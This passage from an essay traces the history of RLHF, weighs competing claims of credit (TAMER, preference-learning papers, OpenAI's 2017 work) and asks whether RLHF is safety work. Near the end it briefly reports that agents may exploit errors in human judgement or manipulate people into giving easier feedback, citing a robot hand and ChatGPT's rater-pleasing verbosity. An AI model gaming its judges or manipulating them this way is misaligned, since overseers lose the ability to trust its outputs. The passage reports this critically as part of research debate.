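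This selection is reasonable for someone who wants to train a chatbot, since TAMER's update rule for Tetris would be of little use. Nathan Lambert is open about the choice in *A Tiny History of RLHF*, a chapter in a Manning textbook. Lambert divides the history into three periods, the first running up to 2018, describes the chapter as "intentionally focused on recent work that led to ChatGPT", and refers readers to the surveys for the rest. Without such a note, a beginner may well conclude that nothing happened before 2017.

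### Histories that begin earlier

Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF "in its modern guise" to the French and German papers of 2011. They describe those papers as following a longer tradition in which people rewarded agents, advised them on actions or criticized what they had done. This account fits the published record better than one that starts in 2017.

Although Kaufmann and colleagues credit the academic groups with the origin of RLHF, their survey defines the subject partly by a feature that OpenAI and DeepMind made practical in 2017. It concentrates on methods in which the agent learns from a reward model and can keep working without waiting for a person. They consider this independence essential for practical use, and write that it distinguishes RLHF from more direct ways of involving people. The French group's robot, by contrast, had to wait for a verdict before its next demonstration,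 and TAMER learned only while its trainer was giving feedback.

Lambert and colleagues start their history much earlier, with Aristotle's discussion of preferences, and call RLHF "the intellectual culmination of several distinct domains." *The Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 advised people to weigh both how good or bad an outcome is and how probable it is. Jeremy Bentham later argued that pleasures and pains could be calculated, and Frank Ramsey quantified such ideas in 1931. The word "reward" came from psychologists' experiments on animal learning.

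Histories that include Bentham are meant to identify assumptions that RLHF inherited without much discussion, such as the idea that every preference can be measured. Some economists doubt this, because people also have preferences about their own preferences and about other people's. These histories need not suggest that Bentham invented anything like a reward model, so they do not compete with the claims of Knox or Christiano.

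However, Lambert and colleagues give safety research more credit for RLHF in language models than the dates support. They trace this work to the 2018 proposal on reward modelling by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, but by then Christiano had already built a prototype for language, and university researchers had published their first translation experiments. The 2018 proposal is a better starting point for the argument that learned rewards could align very capable systems than for the practice of training text models on feedback.

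They also observe that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse RL, although inverse RL also learns a reward function from human behaviour. They attribute this omission to the way engineers arrived at a stable method. The same explanation may apply to TAMER and early PbRL, since engineers usually cite the working system they started from, and most later developers started from OpenAI's.

Knox makes the boldest claim on the academic side. In *Brad Knox*, a statement published by the Future of Life Institute for a research community it supports, he writes that his dissertation at Texas "pioneered" the RLHF approach, "now a key training step for large language models". This is fair in the wider sense of RLHF but misleading in the narrower sense, because TAMER learned from approval instead of comparisons and used its predictions to choose actions directly. Knox and Stone came closest to the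 narrower sense in 2012, when they trained new RL agents on fixed models of people's approval.

The newer name also appears in only some versions of Knox's biography. MATS's *Brad Knox* has much the same text as the university's page but credits him with pioneering human-in-the-loop RL and does not mention RLHF. Both describe the same work, but the university's page makes him sound like a founder of the method behind ChatGPT because it uses the newer name.

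### Why citation counts would not settle it

Comparing citations of the 2017 paper, the survey by Wirth and colleagues and TAMER would mostly measure how many people work on language models, so it isn't a neutral way to divide the credit. Far more researchers have written about chatbots since 2022 than wrote about training robots by key press, and many of them cite the 2017 paper as the standard reference for RLHF.

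Credit for the academic work is also divided among more papers. A writer acknowledging early work on comparisons can choose from several papers by the French group, several by the German group and one from Oregon, or cite only the survey. TAMER has separate papers from 2008 and 2009, and the 2017 system has a preprint and a conference version. Databases differ in how they merge versions of a paper and whether they count preprints, so citation counts from different databases or dates are not comparable.

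Even a perfect citation count would not distinguish an author who used a paper's method from one who copied the reference from someone else's introduction. Citations can show which paper people treat as the origin, so they provide evidence about RLHF's reputation, but little evidence about who had the idea first or whose work was necessary for what came later.

### How the Texas research joined the safety field

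The academic and safety communities have since moved closer together, and Knox's career is an example. In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, Knox explains why he cares about existential safety, the prevention of AI catastrophes that could threaten humanity's survival. He recalls ending his dissertation defence with the hope that RLHF would help people teach AI to align with their interests. He adds that his thinking in those years was "not explicitly focused on existential risk", but that he was already considering how to align AI with people.

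Knox wrote this years later for an audience interested in AI risk, so it is better evidence of his present views than of his motives in 2008. The early papers give more ordinary reasons, such as letting people without programming skills teach an agent. But they were clearly about telling a machine what people want, which is also a central problem in alignment research.

Knox came back to the subject when he returned to academia to work on RL for self-driving cars and became interested in how a car could learn to drive the way people want. Some published reward functions for driving are alarming even to someone who doesn't believe in superintelligence. Knox reports in the same statement that they rank a policy that crashes 4,000 times more often than a drunk American teenager above one that safely refuses to drive.

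Knox is now a mentor at MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers. He also co-leads the AI+Human Objectives Initiative at the University of Texas with the linguist Kyle Mahowald and the philosopher Harvey Lederman. According to UT Austin's *The AI+Human Objectives Initiative*, the group is building a community of researchers who want the social impact of advanced AI to match human goals and values. Its other members work in philosophy, journalism and environmental studies.

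Safety funders support this work. Good Ventures, which makes grants on Open Philanthropy's advice, lists a gift of $885,000 over two years to the university for AI safety research and field-building led by Knox and the philosopher Christian Tarsney. The initiative received a grant in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, according to UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes*. UT Austin has also publicised Knox's studies of how people form preferences.

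These ties do not change the history. A grant in 2025 cannot turn a Tetris experiment from 2008 into safety-motivated research.

### Does RLHF count as safety work at all?

Who invented RLHF is a separate question from whether it makes AI safer. Someone could accept that a safety team built the 2017 system and still regard the result as ordinary product engineering.

OpenAI gave critics of the safety label some support in its InstructGPT announcement. It said one could think of the training as something that "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but users struggled to bring out with prompts. The training took less than 2 percent of the computing power and data used to train the original model. A method that makes a model's hidden abilities available to customers with so little extra computing power and data looks a lot like an improvement in capabilities.

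In the same announcement, OpenAI also explained why a safety method should keep a model useful. Early versions of InstructGPT had become worse at some standard language tasks, a decline that OpenAI called an "alignment tax". Companies are less likely to adopt a safety method that makes their models less useful. Christiano had argued along similar lines in 2015. This is a good reason to make a safety method commercially attractive, but a commercially attractive method such as RLHF improves safety only if it also reduces some risk.

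The evidence from 2022 is mixed. InstructGPT repeated fewer common falsehoods than GPT-3, made up facts less often and produced somewhat less toxic text. OpenAI found no significant improvement in sexual or violent content or in insults to protected groups, because both models produced such text at an equally low rate. It also warned that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse, since it will follow harmful ones too. RLHF can train a model to refuse such instructions, though, as Anthropic did using separate comparisons for harmlessness. The technique makes a model more likely to do what its judges reward, so whether it makes the model safer depends on what they reward.

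A deeper objection is that judges reward what looks good to them. Kaufmann and colleagues describe how an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, or to manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. OpenAI's robot hand exploited such errors by accident in 2017. ChatGPT had a milder form of the problem at its release. OpenAI admitted that it was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred long answers that looked more thorough, and that RL training had "no source of truth" to correct confident mistakes.

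Defenders of RLHF accept most of this. Kaufmann and colleagues call it an important early step towards alignment and a foundation for better methods, and OpenAI described the InstructGPT models as "far from fully aligned or fully safe". Christiano likewise defends simple RLHF as a basis for methods that help people judge what they cannot judge alone. This reply convincingly answers the charge that safety researchers mistook RLHF for a complete solution. It is a weaker defence of a company that relies on RLHF alone, because planned improvements do not improve a model already in use.

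People also disagree about whose wishes a safe model should follow. OpenAI acknowledged that it had aligned InstructGPT with its labellers, with the researchers who instructed them and, less directly, with its customers. It then asked labellers who had produced none of the training data to compare the models, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labellers had. The model had therefore not merely learned the tastes of a few individuals. But both groups came from the same two contracting services, so the test could not show how well the model suited anyone else. OpenAI added that when a text mainly affects a minority group, that group's preferences should count for more than the average labeller's.

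Leike and colleagues claimed in 2018 that reward modelling works with any ethical view, given enough feedback. Lambert and colleagues answer that application developers must then specify which ethics they used and how they weighed different people's preferences.
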